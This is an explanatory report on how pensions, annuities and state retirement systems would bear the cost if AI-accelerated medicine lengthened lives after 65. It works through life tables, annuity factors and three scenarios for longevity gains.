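# How pension and annuity systems would absorb AI-accelerated gains in human lifespan

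## How lifelong incomes are promised, funded and insured

A pension is an income that a person draws after retiring, usually until death. A life annuity is a similar income bought from an insurer, which takes a lump sum and makes regular payments for as long as the buyer lives. Whoever promises such an income must decide how much money to set aside without knowing how many payments they will have to make. Longevity risk is the risk that people live longer than the payer assumed. Rapid medical progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is one way this could happen, though the possible size of that progress is still very uncertain.

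Between 1960 and 2010, remaining life expectancy at age 65 in England and Wales rose from 11.2 to 17.5 years for men and from 14.4 to 20.2 years for women, as Blake, Cairns and colleagues (2013) report in *The New Life Market*, a survey of the trade in longevity risk. They argue that the unforeseen part of the rise is what threatens pension schemes, because a scheme that had foreseen all of it could have charged higher contributions or set a later pension age from the start.

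### Death rates and life expectancy

Actuaries, who work out what pensions and insurance will cost, start from a life table. It gives the death rate at each age, which is the share of people that age who die within a year. Actuaries apply those rates in turn to an imaginary group to find how many are still alive at each birthday.

In a group of 1,000 people aged 65, suppose 1% die within a year and the death rate rises by a tenth with each year of age. Death rates in rich countries roughly follow this pattern, though real tables are less smooth. After a year, 990 people are alive. The death rate at 66 is 1.1%, so 979 reach 67. Life expectancy at 65 is the total number of years the group lives from that age until everyone has died, divided by 1,000, which here is 20.9 years.

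That figure is a period life expectancy. It assumes today's death rates at every age, as if someone now 65 would face, at 85, the same risk that 85-year-olds face today. This has usually underestimated how long people live, because death rates at older ages have tended to fall. The yearly percentage fall in the death rate at a given age is called mortality improvement. If every death rate in the example improves by 1% a year, people now aged 65 will face a death rate at 85 about 18% below today's. Their average remaining life becomes 22.3 years, and the extra 1.4 years depend entirely on that forecast of improvement. The new figure is a cohort life expectancy, which follows one generation through the death rates it is likely to face. This report uses cohort life expectancy from here on unless otherwise stated.

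The table follows the same 1,000 people under three assumptions about improvement.

| | No improvement | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 65 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alive at 75 | 852 | 859 | 872 |
| Alive at 85 | 558 | 598 | 669 |
| Alive at 95 | 179 | 250 | 401 |
| Life expectancy at 65 (years) | 20.9 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

### The price of an income for life

A payment due in the future costs less than its face value today, because money set aside now earns interest. At 3% a year, 74 grows to about 100 in ten years, so 100 due in ten years is worth about 74 today. This calculation is called discounting, and the interest rate used in it is the discount rate.

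The annuity factor is the sum needed today to pay 1 a year for the rest of a person's life. For each future year, the actuary takes the probability that the person is still alive and multiplies it by the discount factor, which is the value today of 1 due in that year. The annuity factor is the total over all years:

$$a(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} p(x,t) \times \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *x* is the person's age now, *p(x,t)* is the probability of being alive *t* years later, and *r* is the discount rate. The probabilities come from the life table. With mortality improvement of 1% a year, a 65-year-old has a 598 in 1,000 chance of living to collect the payment due at 85. To value a pension of 20,000 a year, the payer multiplies the factor by 20,000.

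Longer lives raise the probabilities of survival, especially to the oldest ages. In the table, the columns hardly differ at 75 but are far apart at 95. Discounting reduces the value of the most distant payments most, so an error about lifespans costs more when interest rates are low. An insurer that sells a fixed annuity has to estimate both death rates and interest rates by the day of the sale, and cannot charge the customer more later.

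### What a pool can and cannot remove

Average lifespan is of little help to a retiree relying only on their own savings. Under the 1% assumption, 141 of the 1,000 die before 75 and 250 are still alive at 95. Someone who budgets for 22 years has a fair chance of running out of money and a fair chance of leaving a lot unspent.

If the 1,000 retirees put their savings into one fund that pays each of them for life, the expected number still alive at 85 is 598. The actual number will fall between about 568 and 628, or 5% either side, 19 times in 20. With 100,000 members, the margin shrinks to about 0.5%. Money left by those who die early pays for those who live long, and the larger the pool, the more reliably the two balance. Pooling therefore nearly eliminates individual longevity risk, the risk that one person outlives the average.

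Suppose instead that the fund planned for death rates to fall by 1% a year and they fall by 3%. When its members are 85, it has 669 pensions to pay, 12% more than planned. When they are 95, it has 401 instead of 250, or 60% more. Recruiting another 99,000 members would not help, because a fund a hundred times larger would have a shortfall a hundred times larger. Everyone's chances of survival have risen together, so there are no extra early deaths to offset the cost of the extra late ones. This is systematic longevity risk, which Blake and colleagues call macro-longevity risk. They identify its core as trend risk, the risk of misjudging how fast death rates will fall.

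The error also takes a long time to detect. After ten years, 872 of the fund's 1,000 members are alive instead of the expected 859, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The fund's managers would need data from a much larger population to know that the trend had changed, and by then they would have been paying pensions based on the old assumption for a decade.

Since no pool can absorb systematic longevity risk, somebody has to bear it, and the five arrangements below differ mainly in who that is.

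### Five arrangements and their size

Pension assets in the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached $78 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *Pensions and insurance*. That total excludes most of what governments have promised, because state pensions are largely not backed by a fund.

With an **insured annuity**, an insurer guarantees the income in return for a lump sum. If everyone lives longer, the insurer must cover the extra payments, first from its profits and then from its owners' capital. The buyer loses only if the insurer fails. *Insurance and the Longevity Economy* (Bhattacharya-Craven, Heitmueller and Schanz, 2025) notes that most life insurance business now covers the risk of outliving one's savings, whereas it once mainly covered early death. The Investment Company Institute, the trade body for investment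 funds, put US annuity reserves outside retirement accounts at $2.6 trillion in March 2026 (*Retirement Assets Total $47.6 Trillion in First Quarter 2026*, 2026). This figure overstates the amount backing lifelong incomes, since many Americans use annuity contracts as savings accounts and never convert them into an income.

In an **employer defined benefit scheme**, the employer promises a set income for life, commonly tied to salary and years of service, and builds up a fund to pay it. If everyone lives longer, the employer must pay more into the fund. When the employer is the state, taxpayers pay the extra. In the United States, government schemes of this type held $10.0 trillion in March 2026 and private ones $3.0 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute. Private schemes in the United Kingdom held £1,118 billion in November 2025, as Stapleton reported in *PPF surplus rises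 to £257.6bn following index update*. Only 4% of those schemes still admit new members, according to *The Purple Book 2025* from the Pension Protection Fund, which compensates members when a sponsoring employer goes bust. Schemes closed to new members are still exposed to rising lifespans, because their youngest members may still be drawing pensions in half a century or more.

Defined benefit schemes held 31.9% of pension assets at the end of 2024, down from 39.7% ten years earlier, across the 44 countries and territories in the OECD's *Pension assets grew to a record level in 2024*. The same chapter gives these schemes' funding ratios (assets divided by the present value of the pensions owed) as 123% in the United Kingdom and 74.5% in the United States, where public schemes are less well funded than corporate ones. The present value is calculated using an annuity factor, which depends on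 forecast death rates, so a scheme with a comfortable surplus on one forecast may have much less on another.

An employer can also pay an insurer to take on the risk. In a buy-out, the insurer takes over the pensions and the scheme closes. In a buy-in, the scheme continues and holds an insurance policy that covers some or all of its payments. A longevity swap covers only the risk that members live longer than expected. The scheme makes a fixed series of payments and receives payments equal to the pensions actually due. Blake and colleagues give the example of a company whose scheme holds assets of 85 against pensions that its own actuary values at 100. The insurer values them at 120, so the company must add 35 to transfer them. In the United States, employers paid $48.1 billion in buy-out premiums in 2024, according to the OECD. In the United Kingdom, policies bought from insurers now make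 up almost 13% of the assets of private defined benefit schemes, the highest share the Pension Protection Fund has recorded.

A **collective pension** also pays an income for life from a pooled fund, but the fund may raise or cut that income when lifespans or returns differ from the forecast. If everyone lives longer, members bear the cost through smaller pensions or smaller increases, because no employer or insurer makes up the difference. Dutch pension plans held about $1.8 trillion at the end of 2024, 1.5 times the country's annual output. The OECD counted nearly all of this as defined benefit at the end of 2023, but Dutch law requires existing plans to move to a new system by 2028. The OECD labels the new plans defined contribution, although most members will still draw a lifelong income from a shared pool. The trade magazine IPE reported that Dutch pension assets shrank by 2.8% in 2025,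 mainly because funds lost money on bonds and on their hedges against falling interest rates. Britain's collective pensions are far smaller in total, and its first scheme, Royal Mail's, opened only in 2024.

A **defined contribution account** is a personal fund that a worker and usually an employer pay into, with no promised retirement income. If everyone lives longer, the owner must save more, work longer or spend less each year. An owner who buys an annuity passes the risk of outliving the money to an insurer from then on, at whatever price the insurer charges at the time. Over the past ten years, assets in these accounts grew by 9.4% a year in the largest pension markets, against 3.2% for defined benefit schemes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DC Savings Drove Global Pension Growth in 2025*. In the United States, employers' defined contribution plans held $13.8 trillion in March 2026, and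 individual retirement accounts, which people open for themselves, held another $18.2 trillion. Together they make up two-thirds of the Investment Company Institute's total for retirement assets, so most of Americans' retirement savings are not guaranteed to last.

A **pay-as-you-go state pension** pays this year's pensions from this year's contributions and taxes, with little or no fund behind it. If everyone lives longer, workers must pay more, or pensioners must accept less or start later. A government can delay the choice by borrowing or drawing on a reserve. OECD countries held $7.3 trillion in such reserves at the end of 2025, but these pensions depend mainly on the workforce, which is shrinking relative to the number of pensioners. For every 100 people aged 20 to 64, there were 22 aged 65 or over in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and there will be 52 by 2050, according to the OECD's *Rapidly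 ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). Low birth rates account for part of that rise, so these systems would be under strain even if lifespans stopped increasing.

Countries mix the five in very different proportions. The table shows pension plan assets, from the OECD's *Assets earmarked for retirement*, and yearly public pension spending, from the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. The two columns cannot be added together because the first measures accumulated savings and the second measures spending per year.

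| Country | Assets in pension plans, end of 2024 (% of GDP) | Public pension spending, 2025 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 153.3 | 5.3 |
| Netherlands | 150.9 | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 78.4 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 29.2 | 9.1 |
| France | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| Italy | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| Germany | 6.4 | 10.5 |

In Italy, France and Germany, the cost of an unexpected jump in lifespans would fall mostly on the public budget. In the United States, individual savers, employers, insurers and the state would share it. The OECD expects public pension spending across 32 countries to rise from an average of 8.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 10.0% in 2050. That projection already accounts for the longer lifespans in official forecasts, and for later pension ages and lower benefits already in law. Any gain in lifespan from AI beyond those forecasts would add to the projected spending.

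## How much AI could lengthen lives, and how soon

Estimates of what AI could add to human life range from a few months per medical advance to a doubling of the lifespan. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI will help find drugs that slow ageing itself, or only better treatments for one disease at a time. Much of the debate is also about life expectancy at birth, but pension and annuity providers need to know how long people will live after 65. Even an accurate forecast of life expectancy at birth can be of little use for estimating that.

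### A century of biology in ten years

The boldest forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That period would begin once there is AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thought such AI could exist as early as 2026.

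Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries are tools, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He therefore thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time however clever the experimenter is, and some must wait for the results of others.

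His argument from there to a doubled lifespan is much shorter. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, he writes, so another century's worth of progress would take it to 150. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. He acknowledges that he is describing a world in which everything goes right and that his predictions rest on no rigorous method. He also concedes in a footnote that slowing ageing is a different biological problem from curing diseases. Even if AI did double the lifespan within the decade, he notes, people might not know it yet.

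The trend Amodei relies on does not lead to a lifespan of 150. Much of the twentieth-century rise came from saving infants and children, and rich countries cannot repeat that gain. Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, find that women's life expectancy at birth in the world's leading country has risen by an average of 0.18 years per calendar year since 1836. A straight line fitted to the record gives the more familiar figure of 0.25. At these rates, life expectancy at birth would rise by 18 to 25 years in a century. The projected gain at 65 is smaller. The pensions consultancy WTW notes that current UK projections take life expectancy at 65 from about 23 years to about 30 over the next hundred years. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would deliver that gain in ten years, but it would still be only about 7 years. To get far beyond that, AI would have to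 help medicine slow ageing, which medicine has not done before.

Amodei repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, calling a doubled lifespan "not at all crazy", according to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes his earlier vision as one of a civilisation that had already dealt with AI's risks.

### Whether the gains are running out

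Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and three colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nature Aging* in October 2024. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in ten populations: the eight countries with the longest lives, Hong Kong and the United States. They define radical life extension as life expectancy rising by 0.3 years per calendar year, roughly the twentieth-century pace. Between 2010 and 2019, life expectancy rose by less than 0.2 years per calendar year in eight of the ten populations, according to a summary by the physician Peter Attia.

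Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys in Hong Kong will reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. Olshansky's team thinks survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can markedly slow ageing, according to Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer*. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky notes that most deaths now occur between the ages of 65 and 95. Few early deaths are left to prevent, and delaying a death in old age adds far fewer years than preventing one in childhood.

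Patricio and Baudisch dispute the slowdown, at least for the leading country. A record can appear to flatten because the average yearly gain has shrunk, or because yearly gains have become steadier around the same average. They fitted a model in which both the average and the variability could change at any date. They estimate a 7% probability that the average has changed since 1836 and a more than 99% probability that the variability has, with the steadiest gains in recent decades.

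Their result is stronger for the long run than for the recent past. They find only a 1% probability that the average yearly gain changed within the last ten years, but ten noisy yearly figures could hide a fairly large slowdown. They also fitted the model separately to six countries that have held the record, and in five of them the average gain never changed. Japan's fell from about 0.37 years per calendar year to 0.18 in the late 1980s, when the country stopped catching up and took the lead. The United States, one of the ten populations that Olshansky's team compares, is not among the six. Patricio and Baudisch accept that a single country can slow while the record keeps rising, and they say their findings do not rule out a future limit.

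A slowdown in life expectancy gains matters to pensions mainly if it occurs at older ages. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For those born later, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, which is 37–52% smaller. But in Switzerland, the paper's worked example, ages under 20 account for 70% of the slowdown and ages over 60 for only 5%. The contribution from people over 60 fell from 0.11 years to 0.09. Life expectancy at birth is rising more slowly mainly because so few children now die that there is little room for further improvement, which barely affects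 pension costs.

Regions with lower life expectancy also have room to catch up. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) followed 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the tenth of regions where men live longest, men's life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s. In the bottom tenth, the annual gain fell from 129 days to 59. They call progress in the leading regions remarkably stable, although women's gains there dropped from 60 days a year to 44. They link the overall slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74. Since some regions already have much lower death rates at those ages, part of any gain from AI could come from spreading existing care more widely, without advances in biology.

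The two camps disagree less about ageing itself than they seem to. Olshansky's team, quoted in Medical Brief, calls radical extension implausible only "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of ageing", and sees reason for optimism in current research. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies for the advocates that past trends are a poor guide to medicine that treats the cause of age-related diseases, because they come from medicine that treated only the diseases. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) describes broad agreement that further progress depends on slowing ageing. The camps still dispute whether drugs that slow ageing will arrive, and when.

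### Why one cure adds little

The imaginary group of 1,000 people aged 65 in the previous section shows why slowing ageing matters so much. Their death rate rises by 10% with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every seven years. If medicine eliminated a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age, their remaining life expectancy would rise from 20.9 years to 23.3. The people saved would still be ageing, and most would die of something else within a decade or two.

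A drug that halved the speed of ageing from 65 onwards would raise life expectancy at 65 by nearly ten years, to 30.7 years. An 85-year-old would then have the death rate that a 75-year-old has today. To match that gain with cures alone, medicine would have to prevent about two of every three deaths at every age.

Existing drugs fit this pattern. Statins, which lower cholesterol, add an average of seven months to the lives of men who start them at 50, but 93% of the men gain nothing and the other 7% gain more than eight years each. Richard Faragher, a biologist of ageing, and Guy Coughlan, a specialist in pension risk, cite these figures in the *Longevity Bulletin* (2026) of the IFoA, the UK actuaries' professional body. They see a better precedent in drugs for high blood pressure, which doctors once regarded as a natural part of growing old. In trials, treating it cut strokes by 35–40% and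 heart failure by more than half. It also helped to reduce US death rates from stroke and coronary heart disease by about 60% between 1979 and 2007.

Biologists now count twelve "hallmarks" of ageing, mechanisms that each contribute to many diseases. One is the build-up of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay alive and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. When researchers engineered mice so that they could clear these cells, the animals' maximum lifespan rose by up to 37%. Drugs called senolytics aim to do the same in people by killing senescent cells. Faragher and Coughlan write that about 30 senolytic trials were at various stages in June 2026 and that at least two earlier ones had produced modest successes, but that roughly 90% of all clinical trials fail.

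Even if a drug worked, proving it would be hard, because a trial that waits for people to die of old age takes decades. The planned TAME trials of the diabetes drug metformin would instead measure how long people with one age-related disease take to develop a second. They would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years at 14 US institutions (Faragher 2023, *Breaking the Dam*). Success could persuade the US regulator to approve drugs against ageing in general. But a six-year trial would take up more than half of the decade in which Amodei expects a century of progress.

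### From a candidate drug to fewer deaths

AI speeds up some stages of drug development much more than others, with the clearest gain in finding a molecule worth testing. Woo (2025), in *AI as a Principal Driver of Mortality Improvement*, an essay for the US Society of Actuaries, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to halve the time it takes to discover a medicine. Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which most drugs act on. Woo also mentions a neural network that screened more than 800,000 molecules for senolytic activity and picked out three drug candidates.

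AI helps less with trials, the next stage. It can find suitable patients and clean up data, which saved several months in Pfizer's COVID vaccine trials. Woo thinks this kind of automation might also halve trial times. That seems optimistic for anti-ageing drugs, because AI cannot shorten the wait to see whether patients stay healthy. Amodei says researchers need a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let them judge a drug within months, but nobody can yet count on having one.

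The later stages of drug development still take years, even for the most advanced drug from generative AI. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, so around 2030. Rentosertib treats scarring of the lungs, and even complete success against that disease would hardly raise national life expectancy.

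Approval can be quick when a drug plainly works. Amodei argues that most trials are slow because most new drugs barely help, so detecting the benefit takes huge studies. He contrasts this with the COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. A drug with a large effect on ageing might be approved similarly fast, though it would also have to be safe for healthy people to take for decades.

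The last stage is getting the drug to patients and keeping them on it. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurers' research body, lists high costs, operational complexity and uncertain financing among the obstacles to AI-enabled medicine. GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, which imitate a gut hormone that curbs appetite, are the best recent evidence of how much this stage matters. Around 1990, the endocrinologist John Eng found a similar hormone in a lizard's venom. US regulators approved the first GLP-1 drug for diabetes in 2005, one for weight loss in 2014 and the more powerful semaglutide for weight loss in 2021.

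In *GLP-1s and Mortality Risk*, Russell, Gaskell and Falkous of the reinsurer RGA (a company that insures insurers) estimate that US death rates in 2045 will be 3.5% lower with GLP-1 drugs than without them. That is their central estimate, within a range of 1.0% to 8.8%. For the United Kingdom, it is 2.0%, within a range of 0.5% to 5.3%. The US reduction is largest at ages 45 to 59, at 5.1%, and falls to 1.8% from age 85, because the very old are less likely to take the drugs and have less to gain from them. Swiss Re, another reinsurer, is more optimistic and puts the US figure at 6.4%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Swiss Re study*.

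These are small numbers for some of the world's most successful drugs, 55 years after the discovery that led to them. In the imaginary group, a 3.5% cut in every death rate adds less than four months to life expectancy at 65. Russell and colleagues expect an even smaller effect among people who buy insurance, because they tend to be slimmer than average. They also point out that insurers' forecasts probably allow for medical advances already, in which case insurers already expect part of the gain.

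The estimates could prove too low if GLP-1 drugs do more than reduce weight. Faragher and Coughlan cite a mouse study in which a GLP-1 drug reversed several hallmarks of ageing with hardly any weight loss, and they think the effect on life expectancy could be much greater than weight loss alone would predict. The human evidence is less encouraging so far. In November 2025, two large trials of the GLP-1 drug semaglutide in early Alzheimer's disease missed their main goals.

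Development time limits how much new drugs can lengthen lives in the near term. If developing a drug takes ten years and AI halves that, a drug started in 2027 would reach pharmacies in 2032 at the earliest, and deaths would fall only gradually after that. Most of any gain within ten years would have to come from drugs already in trials, new uses for old drugs, or better delivery of existing care. Old drugs are the most likely source of an unexpectedly large gain. The first senolytic combination pairs the cancer drug dasatinib with the plant compound quercetin, and Faragher and Coughlan estimate that generic versions of such compounds would cost a few pounds per patient per year to produce.

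### What actuaries have estimated

WTW has tried to estimate how much individual advances might each add to UK life expectancy if achieved in the next decade.

| Advance | Gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Widespread screening for many cancers at once | 2 months |
| A drug for Alzheimer's disease | Under 1 month if it delays onset, 3 months if it cures |
| Cancer vaccines that double the effectiveness of treatment | 6 months |
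| Half as many deaths from surgery | Under 1 month |
| Slower progression of diabetes and fewer deaths from it | 6 months |
| Better diet and exercise across the population | 1 year |
| Far fewer deaths among people waiting for treatment | 4 months |

The gains WTW estimates add up to almost three years at most. Since some of them would overlap, WTW considers a couple of years feasible. The largest gain would come from changes in how people live, which AI can encourage through phones and watches but cannot bring about alone. WTW calls the figures crude and subjective, and does not say how likely any of them is. It also warns that AI could shorten lives, for instance by causing job losses or making people more sedentary.

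Woo looks further ahead, using past gains as a baseline. US life expectancy at birth rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015, and health economists attribute 35% of that to drugs and 44% to public health. Woo expects AI to halve drug development times and improve public health, and concludes that the gain between 2030 and 2055 might reach five years. The arithmetic is plausible, since doubling the contribution from drugs alone would bring the total to about 4.5 years. The weak point is the assumption that faster development produces proportionally more benefit, because AI might deliver more drugs that each help only a little.

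A second Society of Actuaries essay, *AI-Driven Disruption* (Shang, 2025), gives larger but less well-supported figures. It sets out gains of 5 years over two or three decades, 10 years from AI-enabled medicine, and 20 years from advances in the science of ageing. Shang offers these as round figures for actuaries to test their models against and derives none of them from data.

The estimates based on ageing research extrapolate from mice. In the 2023 article, Faragher and a co-author assumed that results from well-known mouse studies would roughly carry over to people, and estimated how many years treatments would add to the lives of US women aged 65 by 2040. Making dasatinib and quercetin available immediately would add 2 years. Treatments that cut death rates by 55% within ten years, modelled on a strain of unusually long-lived mice, would add 6 years. A second breakthrough of the same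 size from 2050 would raise that gain to 10 years.

Faragher and Coughlan's newer and more extreme case adds 11.7 years for people who begin treatment at 65. It assumes a drug combination similar to the cancer drug trametinib and the immunosuppressant rapamycin, which together lengthened the lives of mice in a 2025 study. They warn that a gain of this size could cost most annuity insurers more than their entire capital. They present the case as an illustration of what is biologically possible, and it depends heavily on the untested assumption that results in mice would carry over to people. The 2023 article lists reasons for doubt: the effect of targeting any one hallmark probably varies widely between species, and side effects may rule out some treatments.

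### Three scenarios

Three scenarios cover most of this range. All of them concern life after 65.

| Scenario | What happens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-gain | AI adds about one year to life expectancy at 65 beyond current forecasts within ten years | About half of what WTW considers feasible in a decade |
| Fast-gain | Death rates fall by 3% a year instead of 0.74% | A simulation of US public finances by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation |
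| Breakthrough | Life expectancy at 65 rises by about ten years within a decade | The mouse-based cases from Faragher and the IFoA, and the 10-year case from Shang |

The slow-gain scenario takes only half of WTW's figure because current forecasts already assume that medicine will keep improving. Woo's estimate points to a similar gain, since five years over 25 years is about 0.7 years per decade more than the United States gained between 1990 and 2015. Earlier diagnosis, better treatment of cancer and diabetes, and some catching up by regions with lower life expectancy could together produce this scenario without a drug against ageing.

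In the fast-gain scenario, death rates fall about four times as fast as in the US baseline, halving in 23 years instead of 93. Life expectancy at 65 in the imaginary group would be about four years higher than under the baseline. Little of this gain would be visible early on. Death rates after ten years would be 26% lower instead of 7% lower, but most of the extra years come from improvements later in people's retirement. The scenario would require major advances against several important diseases, one after another, and decades of continued improvement.

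The breakthrough scenario requires a treatment that roughly halves the speed of ageing in people who are already old. The treatment would also have to pass its trials, win approval and reach most of the population within ten years. An existing drug with a new use is the only likely route, given how long those stages take. This scenario is the least probable of the three, though WTW, Shang, and Faragher and Coughlan don't assign probabilities to their figures, and there is little evidence for any particular number.

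## What longer lives add to the cost of a pension

Each year added to life expectancy at 65 raises the cost of a lifelong pension by roughly 3–4%. Actuaries use this rule of thumb, and it stays fairly accurate even for gains much larger than any they have dealt with. The exact figure depends on the discount rate, whether the pension rises with prices, and whether death rates drop once or keep falling faster than forecast.

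### A worked example

The calculation assumes, as the earlier sections did for the group of 1,000, that death rates rise by a constant percentage with each year of age. Actuaries call this pattern Gompertz's law. In *The Implied Longevity Curve*, Milevsky, Salisbury and Chigodaev (2014) put the rise at 8–10% for each year of age between 25 and 95. They consider the law, with a later refinement for accidents, a very good approximation for pricing annuities that start between the ages of 55 and 80.

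The law uses two numbers, the modal age at death (the age at which a person is most likely to die) and a measure of how widely deaths spread around that age. The example uses 88 and 10. Milevsky and colleagues used US annuity prices in 2004 to infer the lifespans that insurers assumed, and the simpler of their two models gave a modal age of 88 for men and 93 for women. With a spread of 10, the death rate rises by 10.5% with each year of age, which is at the steep end of the usual range.

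The probability that a 65-year-old is still alive *t* years later is then:

$$p(65,t) = \exp\left[-e^{(65-88)/10}\left(e^{t/10}-1\right)\right]$$

This curve represents the current forecast, including any mortality improvement the forecaster already expects. Adding up the probabilities over all future years gives a life expectancy of 20.1 years at age 65.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously, a payment of 1 due in *t* years is worth $e^{-0.03t}$ today. The table shows this value multiplied by the probability of survival at four ages.

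| Age | Probability of being alive | Value today of 1 due then | Cost today of promising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 85 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 95 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The annuity factor adds up the last column over every age. For a pension that arrives in a steady stream through the year, the sum becomes an integral:

$$a(65) = \int_0^\infty p(65,t)\, e^{-0.03t}\, dt = 14.4$$

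A pension of 20,000 a year therefore costs about 288,000 at 65. Without discounting, the factor would equal life expectancy and the pension would cost about 403,000. Interest earned on the 288,000 covers the difference.

### The cost of the three scenarios

Lowering death rates by about 12% at every age would add the one year of life assumed in the slow-gain scenario. This would raise the annuity factor from 14.4 to 14.9, an increase of 3.6%.

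The fast-gain scenario (death rates falling by 3% a year instead of 0.74%) comes from Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025), in *The Fiscal Frontier*. Here the gap from the forecast widens with time. Ten years from now, death rates are 21% below forecast, and after thirty years they are half the forecast. A 65-year-old gains 3.4 years, and the pension costs 10% more. (The group of 1,000 in the earlier sections gained about four years, because their death rates rose a little more slowly with age.)

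Adding ten years, as in the breakthrough scenario, requires death rates to fall by 69% at every age. The chance of reaching 95 rises from 15% to 55%, and the factor to 19.1. A pension of 20,000 a year then costs about 381,000, or 32% more.

| | Life expectancy at 65 | Factor at 1% | Factor at 3% | Factor at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| Slow gain | 21.1 | 18.7 (+4.5%) | 14.9 (+3.6%) | 12.2 (+3.0%) |
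| Fast gain | 23.5 | 20.4 (+14%) | 15.9 (+10%) | 12.8 (+8%) |
| Breakthrough | 30.1 | 25.6 (+43%) | 19.1 (+32%) | 14.8 (+25%) |
| Nobody dies | No limit | 100 (+459%) | 33.3 (+131%) | 20.0 (+68%) |

The slow-gain and breakthrough figures are for someone who turns 65 after death rates have fallen. People who are already 65 when the breakthrough begins would benefit nearly as much, because few people die between 65 and 75 and most would live to see the lower rates. If death rates fell by the same percentage each year over ten years, today's 65-year-olds would still gain about nine years of life, and their pensions would cost 28% more.

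How medicine produces the gain also affects the cost. Halving the speed of ageing from 65 onwards would add almost as many years as the 69% fall in death rates, but raise the cost of the pension by only 26%. Slower ageing prevents few deaths at 70 but many at 90, so more of the extra payments come in the distant future. Since slower ageing is the more plausible route to a gain of this size, 32% is probably on the high side for a level pension at a 3% discount rate.

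### Interest rates and the ceiling

The breakthrough raises costs by 43% when the discount rate is 1% but by 25% when it is 5%, because most of the added payments are due after age 85. Low rates therefore raise both the cost of a pension at current lifespans and the percentage that longer lives add to it. If AI raised interest rates as well as lifespans, as it does in some economic models, the higher rates would offset part of the cost of longer lives.

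Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in a model pension plan in the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report*. Adding three years to members' lives raised the plan's liabilities by 8% at a discount rate of 6% and by almost 14% at 2%. Pensions in their model rise with inflation of 1% a year, so the equivalent rates for a level pension are about 5% and 1%. At those rates, three extra years add 8.5% and 13.3% in the Gompertz example. The results agree more closely than one should expect, because their plan also includes people still at work.

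A level pension has a maximum cost, however long people live. A perpetuity, which pays a fixed amount every year forever, costs that amount divided by the discount rate. At 3%, a perpetuity of 1 a year costs 33.3, because 33.3 invested at that rate earns 1 a year in interest. A pension that stops at death cannot cost more than this, so the annuity factor at 3% could not exceed 33.3 even if nobody died. At today's factor of 14.4, the payer has already set aside 43% of that maximum, so the worst possible error about lifespans would multiply the cost by 2.3.

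At 5% the ceiling is 20, only 68% above the current cost. At 1% it is 100, more than five times the current cost, so it offers little practical protection.

### Pensions that rise with prices or wages

The ceiling depends on the pension paying the same amount of money each year, but many pensions rise. If the pension rises by a fixed percentage each year, the increases cancel part of the discounting. The cost then depends on the discount rate minus the yearly increase, and the ceiling is 1 divided by that difference. The next table keeps the discount rate at 3% and changes only the yearly increase.

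| Yearly increase in the pension | Factor now | Factor after the breakthrough | Added cost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 19.1 | 32% | 33.3 |
| 2%, for example with prices | 17.9 | 25.6 | 43% | 100 |
| 3% | 20.1 | 30.1 | 50% | None |
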